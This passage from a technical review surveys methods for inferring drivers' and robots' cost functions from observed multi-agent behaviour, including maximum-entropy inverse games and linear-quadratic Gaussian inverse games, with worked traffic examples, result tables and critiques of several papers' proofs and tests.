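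In a local Nash equilibrium, the inequality must hold only for $u_i$ within some small distance of $u_i^*$. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2014) proves that it is enough for each agent's actions to meet the usual conditions for a local optimum (a zero gradient and a negative definite Hessian) with the others' actions fixed. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) notes that a slightly weaker version, which allows zero curvature, is necessary. Two drivers who follow each other along the river road, each at the best speed given the other's, can be in a local Nash equilibrium even though either would save five minutes by taking the motorway.

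In a longer interaction, it also matters whether the agents commit at the start to sequences of actions (an open-loop equilibrium) or choose policies that respond to the current state (a feedback equilibrium). In a feedback equilibrium, a driver who edges towards a gap can expect the car behind to slow down, whereas in an open-loop equilibrium the other car's plan would not change.

### Three models of the other agents

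The easiest way to infer rewards from an interaction is to fit one agent at a time with a single-agent method, treating the other agents as moving obstacles that follow their recorded paths. Another common shortcut is to model all the agents as a single controller that chooses every agent's actions to maximise a shared reward. A game-theoretic model gives each agent its own reward and lets it react to the others' policies.

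On the narrow lane, an analyst who assumes a single controller overestimates how much the drivers dislike moving over. A controller that maximised the sum of the two rewards would move each car over by 0.4 metres. The analyst sees each car move only a third of a metre and infers $c = 2$, twice the true value. The obstacle model gives the right value here because each driver's move is the best reply to the other's recorded move. It fails when the interaction lasts several steps, because it assumes that neither car makes room in response to the other. It also fails when actions are random, because it assumes that each driver knew the other's random errors in advance.

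### The other agent as a random part of the world

*Diversity in Action*, by Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila, extends Levine and Koltun's method to two agents with different rewards. To agent $i$, agent $j$ is part of the surroundings, like a gust of wind whose strength depends on the state. The dynamics are deterministic, but agent $i$ knows only the probabilities $\pi_j$ of what $j$ will do in the current step. The soft Bellman equation for agent $i$ becomes

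$$Q_{i,t}(x_{t-1}, u_{i,t}) = \mathbb{E}_{u_{j,t} \sim \pi_j}\big[r_i(x_t, u_{i,t}, u_{j,t}) + W_{i,t}(x_t)\big],$$

where $W_{i,t}$ is again the logarithm of the integral of the next step's exponentiated $Q_i$. The average over $j$'s action comes before the exponential, so agent $i$ cannot count on a lucky choice by $j$.

Agent $j$ has the same equation with the indices exchanged, and each policy therefore depends on the other. The quadratic approximation turns this circle into a set of linear equations. Muench and colleagues expand each agent's reward to second order around the recorded paths, in the states and actions of both agents, and linearise the dynamics. Both policies are then Gaussian. For the value that agent $i$ maximises at one step, let $h_i$ be the slope in its own action, $M_{ii}$ the curvature in its own action and $M_{ij}$ the cross-derivative between the two agents' actions.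 Measured from the recorded actions, the mean actions satisfy

$$\mu_i = -M_{ii}^{-1}(h_i + M_{ij}\,\mu_j), \qquad \mu_j = -M_{jj}^{-1}(h_j + M_{ji}\,\mu_i),$$

and the covariance of agent $i$'s action is $(-M_{ii})^{-1}$. The cross-derivatives $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$ come from different reward functions, so they need not match.

Suppose the second driver on the narrow lane is three times as averse to moving over as the first, with $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 3$. The equations reduce to $\mu_1 = (1-\mu_2)/2$ and $\mu_2 = (1-\mu_1)/4$, which give mean actions of 0.43 metres for the first driver and 0.14 metres for the second. Each driver's randomness lowers the other's expected reward by a constant, as the gusts did in lane keeping, but doesn't change the mean actions.

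With several steps, $h_i$ also depends on where both agents are, so the solution includes feedback gains, such as how strongly $j$ responds when $i$ strays from the recorded path. Inserting these gains into agent $i$'s equation gives a value $W_i$ that is quadratic in both agents' states, and the recursion passes this value back to the previous step. An agent's earlier actions therefore depend on how the other will react. If neither reward depends on the other agent, the extra terms vanish, leaving Levine and Koltun's recursion.

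The log likelihood of a recording adds up the log probabilities of both agents' actions:

$$\sum_t \big[\log \pi_i(u_{i,t} \mid x_{t-1}) + \log \pi_j(u_{j,t} \mid x_{t-1})\big].$$

Every operation in the recursion is differentiable, so Muench and colleagues use automatic differentiation to compute the gradient of the likelihood through the whole backward pass, then improve all the weights by gradient ascent. One agent's actions also carry information about the other's weights, because each policy depends on both rewards. With more than two agents, the average is taken over all the other agents' policies, and the set of linear equations grows.

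As in the single-agent method, the analyst expands around the recorded paths and so never has to solve the game during the fit. However, the fit takes the order of passing as given. If one car yields, the analyst can learn about comfort and safe distances from its braking, but little about why it didn't go first. To predict new interactions, Muench and colleagues repeat the approximation around its own output until the output stops changing. They note that this finds local equilibria at best, since an agent might have a better response far from the current path.

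### Recovering known weights

In Muench and colleagues' main test, two agents start 40 units apart and walk to a common goal in 14 steps, with $x_t = x_{t-1} + u_t$. Both receive the reward

$$r = -\Big[\alpha_3 \lVert u_1 + u_2\rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{2}\big(\alpha_1 \lVert x_i\rVert^2 + \alpha_2 \lVert u_i\rVert^2\big)\Big],$$

where the subscripts on $x$ and $u$ now number the agents and the bars denote the length of a vector. The term with $\alpha_3$ is the interaction, and its penalty disappears when the agents make opposite moves. The true weights were $(0.2, 1.0, 3.0)$. From 2,000 simulated walks by independent agents, the method recovered all three to the precision reported. It did so again when one agent had the weights $(0.4, 1.5, 2.5)$ instead, a case that a single controller with a shared reward cannot represent.

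Muench and colleagues then generated 2,000 walks with a central controller that had the original shared reward, and fitted the model of independent agents to them. The estimates were $(0.1, 0.5, 1.6)$, about half the true weights. The average walks were practically identical under the two kinds of control, so the error must come from how the individual walks scatter around the average.

The last step of the walk is enough to explain it. If the two actions differ from their means by $d_1$ and $d_2$ in one direction, the reward falls by

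$$4.2\,d_1^2 + 4.2\,d_2^2 + 6\,d_1 d_2 .$$

Each agent's own curvature is $0.2 + 1 + 3 = 4.2$, and the coupling is 3. A central controller draws both deviations jointly, so one can offset the other. The deviations have correlation $-3/4.2 = -0.71$ and variance $4.2/\big(2(4.2^2 - 3^2)\big) = 0.243$ each. An independent agent must average over the other's deviation, which removes the cross term and leaves a variance of $1/(2 \times 4.2) = 0.119$. Central control therefore makes the variance 2.04 times larger. Over the whole walk, Muench and colleagues measured a correlation of $-0.7$ and a ratio of 1.9.

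As in the cyclist example, the scatter sets the scale of the weights. An analyst who attributes the extra scatter to independent agents infers weights that add up to 2.2 instead of 4.2, and so concludes that the agents are about half as consistent as they really are. Which model is right depends on the agents. Two strangers on a pavement, for example, have no way to coordinate their random deviations.

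The obstacle model produced a more harmful error. Muench and colleagues simulated independent agents with different rewards and estimated each agent's reward with Levine and Koltun's original method, repeating this with three random seeds. The table gives the midpoints of the estimates.

| | Goal ($\alpha_1$) | Effort ($\alpha_2$) | Interaction ($\alpha_3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, true | 0.40 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
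| First agent, inferred | 0.25 | 1.03 | 1.95 |
| Inferred / true | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Second agent, true | 0.20 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Second agent, inferred | 0.12 | 0.72 | 2.05 |
| Inferred / true | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The last step also explains most of this shrinkage. The obstacle model assumes that the second agent knew the first agent's deviation $d_1$ and offset it by moving $-(3/4.2)\,d_1$. The real agent did not know $d_1$, so the missing response looks like extra noise. If the ratios of the weights stay fixed, this noise shrinks the second agent's weights to 67% of their true size and the first agent's to 75%. In the experiment, the inferred weights summed to 69% of the true total for the second agent and 73% for the first.

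One step does not explain why some weights shrank more than others. This unevenness is damaging because it makes the first agent appear to care roughly 21% less about its goal, relative to the interaction, than it does. Shrinking every weight equally would only make an agent look less consistent.

These simulations use the same model as the fit, so they show that the method works when its assumptions hold. Muench and colleagues left real traffic data to future work. They also used the forward version to simulate a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, who hurried across when given a share of the car's reward for progress. The rewards can therefore range from selfish to fully cooperative.

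### Entropic cost equilibrium

Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, give this kind of noisy equilibrium a formal definition. Let $\bar Q_i(x, u_i)$ be the total reward that agent $i$ can expect after taking action $u_i$ in state $x$, averaged over the others' current actions and everyone's later ones. A set of policies is an entropic cost equilibrium if, for every agent and at every step,

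$$\pi_i(u_i \mid x) = \frac{\exp \bar Q_i(x, u_i)}{\int \exp \bar Q_i(x, \tilde u)\, d\tilde u}.$$

The agents draw their actions independently, but each policy depends on all the others through the average. Economists use a similar idea, the quantal response equilibrium, and Mehr and colleagues note that it predicted people's choices in laboratory games much better than the Nash equilibrium did. If $\bar Q_i$ is divided by a temperature, a higher temperature makes an agent's actions more random, and the policies approach a Nash equilibrium as the temperature approaches zero. Mehr and colleagues set the temperature to one, which loses no generality when the analyst can freely scale the weights.

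Their first theorem states that an entropic cost equilibrium is the same as a feedback Nash equilibrium of a modified game, in which each agent's reward at every step includes the entropy of its own policy. With one agent, this is the familiar maximum entropy model.

The proof has a gap, however. The definition of $\bar Q_i$ adds up only ordinary rewards, whereas an agent in the modified game also values the entropy of its later actions. Suppose a driver chooses between a wide road and a narrow one and then chooses a steering input $u$, with reward $-u^2$ on the wide road and $-4u^2$ on the narrow one. Under the maximum entropy policy, the expected reward is $-\tfrac12$ on either road, so the definition makes the two equally probable. But the entropy is higher by $\log 2$ on the wide road, so in the modified game the driver chooses it twice as often as the narrow one. The two calculations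 give the same policy when the entropy of later actions doesn't depend on the state, as in linear-quadratic games.

For those games, Mehr and colleagues derive the equilibrium in closed form. Suppose a driver and a lane-keeping assistant both steer the same car, with $x_t = x_{t-1} + u_{1,t} + u_{2,t}$ and rewards $-(q_i x_t^2 + \rho_i u_{i,t}^2)$. Write $-p_i x^2$ for agent $i$'s remaining value, apart from constants. The mean actions are $-k_i x$, and the gains solve

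$$(\rho_i + p_i)\,k_i + p_i k_j = p_i .$$

The value for the previous step is $q_i + \rho_i k_i^2 + p_i(1 - k_1 - k_2)^2$, and the variance of agent $i$'s action is $1/(2(\rho_i + p_i))$. The general solution has the same structure, with matrices in place of scalars. The mean actions are those of the ordinary linear-quadratic game, so the entropy affects only the spread around them.

With every $q_i$ and $\rho_i$ equal to one, each gain settles at about 0.355, whereas the driver alone would have a gain of 0.618. An analyst who overlooked the assistant would put 0.355 into the single-driver formula, $q/\rho = k^2/(1-k)$, and get 0.2. The analyst would then conclude that the driver cares a fifth as much about staying in the lane as they actually do.

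For other games, Mehr and colleagues start from a guessed trajectory and improve it in rounds. In each round they linearise the dynamics and expand the rewards to second order around the current trajectory, as in forward control, but then solve the resulting game. If the new trajectory strays too far from the previous one, they halve the step.

### Learning by matching features

Mehr and colleagues learn the weights $\theta_i$ by extending Ziebart and colleagues' rule to each agent in turn. If $f_i$ stands for the totals of agent $i$'s features over a trajectory, the update is

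$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[f_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}[f_i]\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The second average comes from solving the game under the current weights and sampling trajectories from the equilibrium. Changing one agent's weights changes everyone's behaviour, so the algorithm solves the game again before it updates the next agent.

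This brings back the inner loop that Muench and colleagues avoid, and the solver may converge to a different order of passing from the one in the data. In return, the learner compares complete simulated interactions with the recorded ones, which Muench and colleagues never do. The update is the gradient of the likelihood only if the other agents' policies stay fixed. The joint likelihood also includes the effect of agent $i$'s weights on the predicted actions of agent $j$, so the two methods can give different answers on a finite dataset.

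Mehr and colleagues first simulated two or three agents who cross paths on the way to their goals. The reward had terms for following a straight line, for effort and for keeping away from others. They learned from 200 trajectories and compared their game method with the obstacle version of Levine and Koltun's method. For each learned reward, they solved the game from new starting positions, simulated it 200 times and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each feature's distribution and the true one. With two agents, the divergences ranged from 0.02 to 0.13 for the game method and from 0.07 to 1.90 for the obstacle method. With three agents, the game method was closer in 15 of 18 comparisons, and the three exceptions were all for effort.

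Agents using the rewards inferred by the obstacle method finished too close to their goals. In one task, the two agents ended 0.14 and 0.25 units away on average, compared with 0.21 and 0.32 under the true rewards and 0.23 and 0.32 under the game method's rewards. In Muench and colleagues' test, however, the obstacle method underestimated the goal's importance relative to the interaction, so it can be biased in either direction.

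The comparison is somewhat unfair to the obstacle method because the demonstrations came from the same approximate solver that the game method uses. Mehr and colleagues also fitted the obstacle method with a generic optimiser whose running time grew with the cube of the trajectory's length, so they cut the demonstrations into shorter pieces. Levine and Koltun's linear-time recursion would have made the cuts unnecessary.

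The second test used 87 real merges from one motorway slip road in China, part of the INTERACTION dataset of drone and camera recordings. The merging car and the car behind it were the players, and the car in front was an obstacle. Mehr and colleagues learned weights for nine features and added a third method to the comparison, the intelligent driver model. This is a formula for following other cars, which they fitted to the same data. Over five seconds, the game method predicted positions clearly better than the obstacle method and about as well as the intelligent driver model. The table compares average speeds (in metres per second) and distances (in metres) in the simulations with those of the human drivers.

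| | Human | Game | Obstacles | Intelligent driver model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of merging car | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.95 | 2.88 |
| Speed of following car | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 2.57 |
| Distance, merging car to leader | 7.77 | 7.44 | 8.04 | 7.95 |
| Distance, merging car to follower | 7.45 | 8.72 | 7.01 | 6.84 |

The game method matches speeds best but does worst on the distance between the merging car and its follower. These two cars are the players, so a model of their interaction should have done best on this distance. Mehr and colleagues suggest that distances are more uncertain. They report no separate test set, and 87 merges at a single slip road are too few to settle the matter.

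### The maximum entropy inverse games of 2019

Inga, Bischoff and colleagues had already applied Levine and Koltun's approximation to games in *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They use a different likelihood for each kind of solution. For cooperating players, they fit one distribution to the sum of all the rewards. For an open-loop Nash equilibrium, they give each player a separate distribution over trajectories, which depends only on that player's weights. For a feedback equilibrium, they first estimate the other players' feedback laws from the data and build them into the dynamics, which leaves a single-agent problem for each player.

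This last approach works well in the shared car. An analyst who measures the assistant's gain of 0.355 can treat the car as correcting 35.5% of each deviation by itself, and the single-agent equations then correctly give $q = \rho$ for the driver. But the analyst needs enough data to estimate the gains, and the form of the feedback law isn't known for most nonlinear games. Mehr and colleagues call this requirement restrictive and also object that the trajectory distributions leave out the coupling between agents.

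Inga and colleagues prove that their estimates are unbiased, in the sense that each player's expected reward, computed with the true weights, is the same under the fitted model as under the true model. The proof assumes that the average features in the data equal the model's expectations. In the non-cooperative cases, each player has a separate distribution over the same trajectories, so the assumption requires all of these distributions to reproduce the same averages. Even when this assumption holds, equal expected rewards do not imply equal weights.

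Their simulations illustrate the difference. Two players tilt a beam to control a ball rolling on it, and each has quadratic penalties on the ball's position and speed, the beam's angle and turning rate, and the player's own torque. In the open-loop game, the second player's estimated weights were within 3% of the truth, but the first player's weight on the beam's angle was estimated as 2.35 instead of 1. In the feedback game, that weight was estimated as $-0.38$, which rewards tilting the beam instead of penalizing it. In the cooperative game, the combined weight on the angle was estimated as 1.2 instead of 11, although Inga and colleagues describe the estimated sum as resembling the true one. All these estimated rewards still reproduced the recorded states to within about 1.3% of their peak values.

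Measurement noise hurt the feedback version most. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, its largest error in the states rose to 30%, while the cooperative version stayed below 2%. Errors in the estimated feedback laws probably carry over into the rewards.

### Later methods and a larger test on real drivers

Recent methods still assume that agents play an equilibrium but replace hand-set parts of the reward with neural networks. *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games* (2025) learns a neural-network cost by maximum likelihood, differentiating through the computation of the Nash equilibrium much as Muench and colleagues differentiate through their recursion. On a simulated social navigation task, the learned policy performed about as well as the true policy.

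In *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy obtained from the quadratic approximation. The penalty grows when agents come close to each other or to an obstacle. They also criticise Mehr and colleagues for leaving the cost of control out of the expansion. As published, that expansion penalises changes from the guessed action, not the action itself, so a driver whose guess already includes hard braking incurs no penalty for continuing to brake hard.

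In simulations with 20 agents swapping places, Liu and colleagues report 4 collisions for their method, 7 for an earlier method with a fixed penalty, and 15 for an open-loop Nash solver. With two agents, all the methods had similar trajectory errors. The reported errors in the weights are impossible to interpret, because the paper defines this error as one minus a cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 2, but lists values as high as 6.5. Liu and colleagues did not test Mehr and colleagues' method.

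The best evidence on how much the choice of model matters for real drivers comes from Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*. They used existing video data from four intersections in Washington, D.C. They built one cost function for drivers and coupled the cars in three ways: as a Nash game, as independent drivers who each assume that the others will ignore everyone, and as a team that minimises the total cost. They tuned the parameters separately for each version by repeatedly simulating the cars and comparing positions.

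In cross-validation on 819 vehicles, with only each car's route given, the game's average position error was 0.33 metres smaller than the independent version's, 0.32 metres smaller than the team's, and 0.93 metres smaller than that of Wu and colleagues' method, which samples paths once before training. The first two differences are statistically significant but small compared with the game's own error, which was 7.42 metres on a further 96 vehicles. One likely reason they are small is that close conflicts were rare in the recordings. The term for avoiding predicted conflicts hardly affected the fit, and Khakpour and colleagues could not determine its weight from the data. In simulated conflicts tighter than any in the recordings, cars following the fitted game collided 43% of the time, until Khakpour and colleagues set that weight by hand and stiffened the penalty for contact.

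## Noisy games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs

Many methods for solving nonlinear games, including the one Mehr and colleagues use, solve a series of simplified games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) developed this approach for any number of players whose aims partly conflict. Its algorithm solved a simulated intersection with two cars, a pedestrian and 14 state dimensions in under a quarter of a second. If the algorithm converges, its strategies are an exact Nash equilibrium of the last simplified game, but not always a local Nash equilibrium of the original one. *Chance-Constrained Iterative Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Shimizu and Chen, 2022) added random disturbances and limits on the probability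 of breaking a safety constraint.

When the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic, no approximation is needed, so any remaining ambiguity comes from the inverse problem itself. Four recent papers study this case with random disturbances. They assume that the analyst knows the dynamics and that the players follow a feedback Nash equilibrium exactly, without the random choices of an entropic cost equilibrium. The scatter in the actions therefore can't be used to find the scale of the cost weights. All the tests use behaviour computed from the model each method assumes, so they can't show how well that model describes people.

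As in lane keeping, gusts that don't depend on the state or the actions leave the equilibrium gains unchanged. They also help the analyst by spreading out the states, which shows how each player responds to different deviations. Without gusts, players who always started from the same state would produce identical demonstrations, and the analyst would see only one state at each moment.

### Weights that change at every step

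A driver may care mostly about collisions while two cars are close and mostly about the destination afterwards. Ren and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, therefore let every weight change at every step. Player $i$'s reward at step $t$ is

$$-\big(x_t^\top Q_{i,t}\, x_t + l_{i,t}^\top x_t + u_{i,t}^\top R_{i,t}\, u_{i,t}\big).$$

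The linear term $l_{i,t}$ lets a player aim for a state other than zero. For instance, penalizing the squared distance from a target $\bar x$ gives $Q = I$ and $l = -2\bar x$.

The analyst first estimates the policies. In equilibrium, each player's action is a linear function of the state plus a constant, so an ordinary regression across demonstrations gives the gains $K_{i,t}$ at each step. The second stage runs the Riccati recursion with the gains known and the weights unknown. Let $F_t = A - \sum_j B_j K_{j,t}$, which describes what is left of a deviation after every player has responded. Then

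$$R_{i,t} K_{i,t} = B_i^\top P_{i,t} F_t, \qquad P_{i,t-1} = Q_{i,t-1} + K_{i,t}^\top R_{i,t} K_{i,t} + F_t^\top P_{i,t} F_t,$$

where $P_{i,t}$ is the matrix version of $p_t$ in lane keeping. Similar equations hold for the linear terms. Once the gains are known, all these equations are linear in the unknown weights, and no player's equations contain another player's weights. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards.

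There are too few equations to find the true weights. Consider the driver and the lane-keeping assistant with two corrections left, and suppose that all the true weights are 1. Each player's gain is 0.355 for the first correction and 0.333 for the last. The last gain shows that the driver weighs deviation and steering equally at that step, and we can set both weights to 1. The first gain then gives one equation for two unknowns,

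$$q_1 = \frac{11\rho_1 - 2}{9}.$$

The true weights $\rho_1 = q_1 = 1$ satisfy it, but so do $\rho_1 = 0.2$ and $q_1 = 0.022$. Drivers with these two sets of weights behave identically alongside the assistant, although the second driver cares only a ninth as much about deviation as about steering in the first step.

The shortage of equations grows with the number of variables. For three cars, each with four state variables and two controls, there are 26 equations per player and step, but 92 unknowns even if $Q$ is symmetric and $R$ is diagonal. Ren and Kamgarpour pick one solution by constrained least squares and claim only that it reproduces the behaviour.

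As published, their constraint requires every unknown entry to be positive, including the linear terms and the off-diagonal entries of $Q$. This rules out the true costs in their first test, which have zeros off the diagonal and at least one negative linear term. Yet across that test's 100 random three-player games of 20 steps each, the recovered costs closely reproduced the policies and trajectories. Costs that differ from the true ones can therefore produce nearly the same behaviour, so the behaviour reveals little about the costs.

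The second test simulated three cars at an intersection without traffic lights and added errors to the recorded actions. The table gives the average errors of the policies and trajectories that the recovered costs produced.

| Input to the method | Gains | Constant part of the actions | States | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 100 demonstrations | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
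| 20 demonstrations | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The poor result with 20 demonstrations is unsurprising because the regression has only seven more observations than unknowns (12 gains and a constant for each control at every step). In theory, halving the error in the policy takes about four times as many demonstrations.

Ren and Kamgarpour also prove that a small error in the policy causes a proportional error in the costs. They measure the cost error from the costs that the algorithm would choose if it knew the exact policy, not from the true costs. The proof assumes that the same constraints bind whether the algorithm fits the estimated policy or the exact one. Errors build up as the algorithm works backwards, so the guarantee is weakest for the earliest steps. If the policy estimate at each of 50 steps is good with 99% probability, the guarantee for the first step holds with a probability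 of about 61%.

### Constant weights and unknown noise

The ambiguity in the lane-keeping example disappears if the analyst knows that the weights stay constant. The last gain gives $q = \rho$, and the equation for the first correction is then consistent with that value. *Inverse Linear—Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (Günther, Thömmes and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption for continuous-time games with a fixed end time. Each player has constant weights on the state, on its own effort and on the other players' efforts, plus separate weights on the final state. The analyst also has to estimate the strength of the noise.

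Their procedure again begins by estimating the gains by regression. The gains change over time because the game has an end. At each chosen moment, the Riccati equation gives linear equations in the same constant weights, and the analyst stacks the equations from $K$ moments. If the number of independent equations is one less than the number of unknowns, the weights are unique up to a common factor, which is the most that can be recovered from behaviour without random choices.

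The condition can hold only if each player's controls directly affect every state variable, which Günther and colleagues express as $\operatorname{rank}(B_i) = n$. Ordinary driving doesn't meet it, because a car's pedals and steering wheel change its speed and heading at once but its position only later, and they don't move the other cars at all. The condition is this demanding partly because the method multiplies the Riccati equation by $B_i$ on both sides, which keeps only information about variables the controls affect directly. The full equation also contains information about variables they affect later.

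For the noise, the analyst subtracts the change that the dynamics predict from the change that occurred. If $\Delta x_{s,k}^{(d)}$ is this difference for state variable $s$, at time step $k$ of demonstration $d$, the maximum likelihood estimate of its noise level is

$$\hat\sigma_s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{DK\,dt}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\Delta x_{s,k}^{(d)}\big)^2},$$

where $D$ is the number of demonstrations and $dt$ the length of a time step. The method thus estimates the costs and the noise from the same recordings, but neither estimate needs the other. The costs come from the gains, which this kind of noise does not affect, and the noise comes from the leftover movements.

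Günther and colleagues simulated 20 trajectories of a game with two players and two state variables, where each player could influence both variables. When they used 20 of the 500 recorded time points, the players' average actions under the estimated costs were off by up to 6% and the variance of the states by 11%. With all 500, these errors fell to 0.005% and 1.7%, and the computing time rose from 1.4 to 17 seconds. The error in the variance levelled off at 100 time points, and they suggest that reducing it further would take more demonstrations.

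They conclude that the method recovers the cost parameters accurately, but they report only trajectory errors, so the reader can't check the parameters. The example also violates the paper's assumption that the states vary at every moment, which the regression needs, because all 20 trajectories begin at the same point.

### Noise that grows with the actions

With motor noise, the two estimates can no longer be made separately, because the noise acts as an extra penalty on effort and changes the gains. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear—Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (Günther, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) treats this case for infinite-horizon games, where the gains are constant. The paper proves that a set of stable linear policies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it satisfies a modified set of Riccati equations. In the model, all the noise comes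 from one shared source, so the noise from one player's action can add to or offset the noise from another's. How strongly a player should act therefore depends directly on how strongly the others act. A companion paper, *Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (Handwerker, Thömmes and colleagues, 2026), gives an algorithm for computing the equilibrium from known costs.

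Instead of picking one set of costs, the inverse method describes all the sets that explain the behaviour. Their example has one state variable and two players:

$$dx = (x + u_1 + u_2)\,dt + (0.2x + 0.3u_1 + 0.2u_2)\,d\omega,$$

where $d\omega$ is a small random shock. The first player has weight $q = 2$ on the state, $\rho = 1$ on its own effort and $s = 0.5$ on the other player's effort. In equilibrium the gains are 1.3515 and 1.2080. Putting these into the modified Riccati equations leaves a single condition on the first player's weights,

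$$q + 1.46\,s = 2.73\,\rho .$$

If $\rho = 1$, the weight $q$ on the state can lie anywhere between 0 and 2.73. A first player who cares little about the state but dislikes the other player's effort behaves exactly like one who cares a lot about the state and not at all about the other's effort. An analyst who assumes that the first player doesn't care about the other's effort gets a unique ratio, $q/\rho = 2.73$, but that ratio is wrong here.

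The second player has a similar condition, and any admissible weights for one player can be paired with any admissible weights for the other. Günther and colleagues checked this by drawing 1,000 sets of weights for each player and testing all million combinations. Every combination satisfied the equilibrium equations to within rounding error, although none was the true one. They used 20 simulated trajectories, but because the players follow their gains without error, a single exact pair of state and actions would have been enough in this example. More demonstrations would not have narrowed the set of possible costs.

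Even costs that pass this test may not predict the behaviour. Günther and colleagues point out that a game with the recovered costs can have several equilibria, only one of which matches the recordings, and a solver might find a different one.

The analyst must also know how each player's actions contribute to the noise, and cannot learn this from the demonstrations. Both actions are always proportional to the state, so the three noise terms combine into one, $-0.447\,x\,d\omega$. An analyst who knows the first player's two effort weights but attributes all the noise to the state can match every trajectory, yet will infer a weight of 1.39 on the state instead of 2. Separating the terms would require deliberately disturbing the players' controls or measuring the noise in another setting.

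In *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games*, Kumar and Reddy (2026) find the same freedom to combine the players' costs in noise-free games whose dynamics include algebraic constraints.

### Limits that the players share

Drivers also keep to limits that are not part of anyone's preferences, such as a minimum distance between cars. With random disturbances, these limits can hold only with some probability. *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (Ren, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2025) replaces each such limit with a stricter linear one on the expected states. Its solver adds a penalty for each limit to every player's cost, solves the game without limits, raises the penalty wherever the players still break a limit, and repeats. The result is a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no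 player can gain by deviating within the limits.

Ren and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, try to recover both the players' costs and the Lagrange multipliers for limits on the expected states. Such a limit acts like an extra linear term in the cost, so the analyst can apply the earlier algorithm as if there were no limits, then split the linear term it finds into the player's own preference and the effect of the limit. The multiplier must be zero wherever the players stay clear of the limit. Ren and Kamgarpour hope to use this split to tell whether a driver turned sharply to reach a destination or to avoid a collision.

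Suppose that a driver passing a cyclist chooses a clearance of $u$ metres, with reward $-(u - m)^2$, and must leave at least one metre on average. The driver leaves exactly one. If $m = 0.2$, the driver would pass much closer without the constraint, and its Lagrange multiplier is $2(1 - 0.2) = 1.6$. If $m = 1$, the multiplier is zero. Every $m$ up to 1 fits the observed clearance equally well. The same difficulty arises in the general game, because wherever a constraint binds, the analyst can raise its multiplier, change the players' own linear terms to compensate, and still have an equilibrium.

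Ren and Kamgarpour leave the question of uniqueness open. Their equation relates the price to the expected states but has no term for the players' own linear preferences. It can determine the price when players have no such preferences, as seems to be the case in their simulation, where all players are drawn to the origin, but not for drivers with destinations, the method's motivating example. In 100 random three-player games, the recovered costs and prices again reproduced the behaviour closely. The algorithm was given the computed equilibrium policies rather than demonstrations. Its new constraint on the weights no longer requires the linear terms to be positive.

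### Using the costs under new conditions

Costs that only reproduce the behaviour can still be useful if conditions change little. Ren and Kamgarpour study this for games without limits. Under new dynamics, they compute one equilibrium from the true costs and another from the recovered costs, then evaluate both using the true costs. The difference in cost is at most proportional to $\epsilon$, a bound on the change in the dynamics and on the numerical error in the recovered costs. The recovered costs need not be close to the true ones, because both sets produce the same behaviour under the original dynamics and small changes in the dynamics change each equilibrium only slightly.

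The constant in this bound grows exponentially with the square of the number of steps. For three players and 20 steps, a factor of $3^{400}$ would be about $10^{191}$, so the bound is too loose to usefully estimate the loss in practice. It also doesn't cover large changes, such as switching off the lane-keeping assistant. Without the assistant, a driver with the true weights removes 60% of a deviation with the first of two corrections. The alternative weights of 0.2 and 0.022, which fitted just as well when the assistant was on, predict 72%.

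In a simulation of three cars crossing an intersection, Ren and Kamgarpour added errors to both the dynamics and the recovered costs. The median loss grew in proportion to the errors up to 0.075 and faster beyond that. At an error of 0.1, the cars no longer crossed as they would have under the true costs.

They also ran three small wheeled robots on four surfaces. They recovered the costs from a policy computed for the laboratory floor. Then, for each surface, they measured how the wheels responded and computed a new equilibrium.

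| | Laboratory floor | Paper | Fabric | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.77 | 2.46 | 6.13 | 42.25 |
| Change in dynamics | 0 | 0.195 | 0.618 | 2.81 |

On the first three surfaces, the loss rises almost linearly. On the wet floor, the wheels slipped and the robots did not move. Ren and Kamgarpour conclude that the costs do not transfer to such different dynamics, but robots using the true costs might have slipped too. The loss appears to compare the robots' real movements with those expected under the true costs, so it includes ordinary errors in the model of the robot. This would explain why the loss is not zero on the original floor. Running the robots with the true costs on every surface would separate these errors from those caused by the inferred costs.

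The table compares the four methods. "Behaviour" means that the recovered costs reproduce the observed policies but may differ from the true costs.

| Method | Horizon | Noise | Constraints | Data used | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and Kamgarpour, 2025 | Finite | Independent of state and actions | None | Exact policy, or 100 demonstrations for three cars (20 were too few) | Behaviour |
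| Günther and colleagues, 2025 | Finite | Independent of state and actions, with unknown strength | None | 20 demonstrations with exact actions | True costs up to scale, if the rank condition holds |
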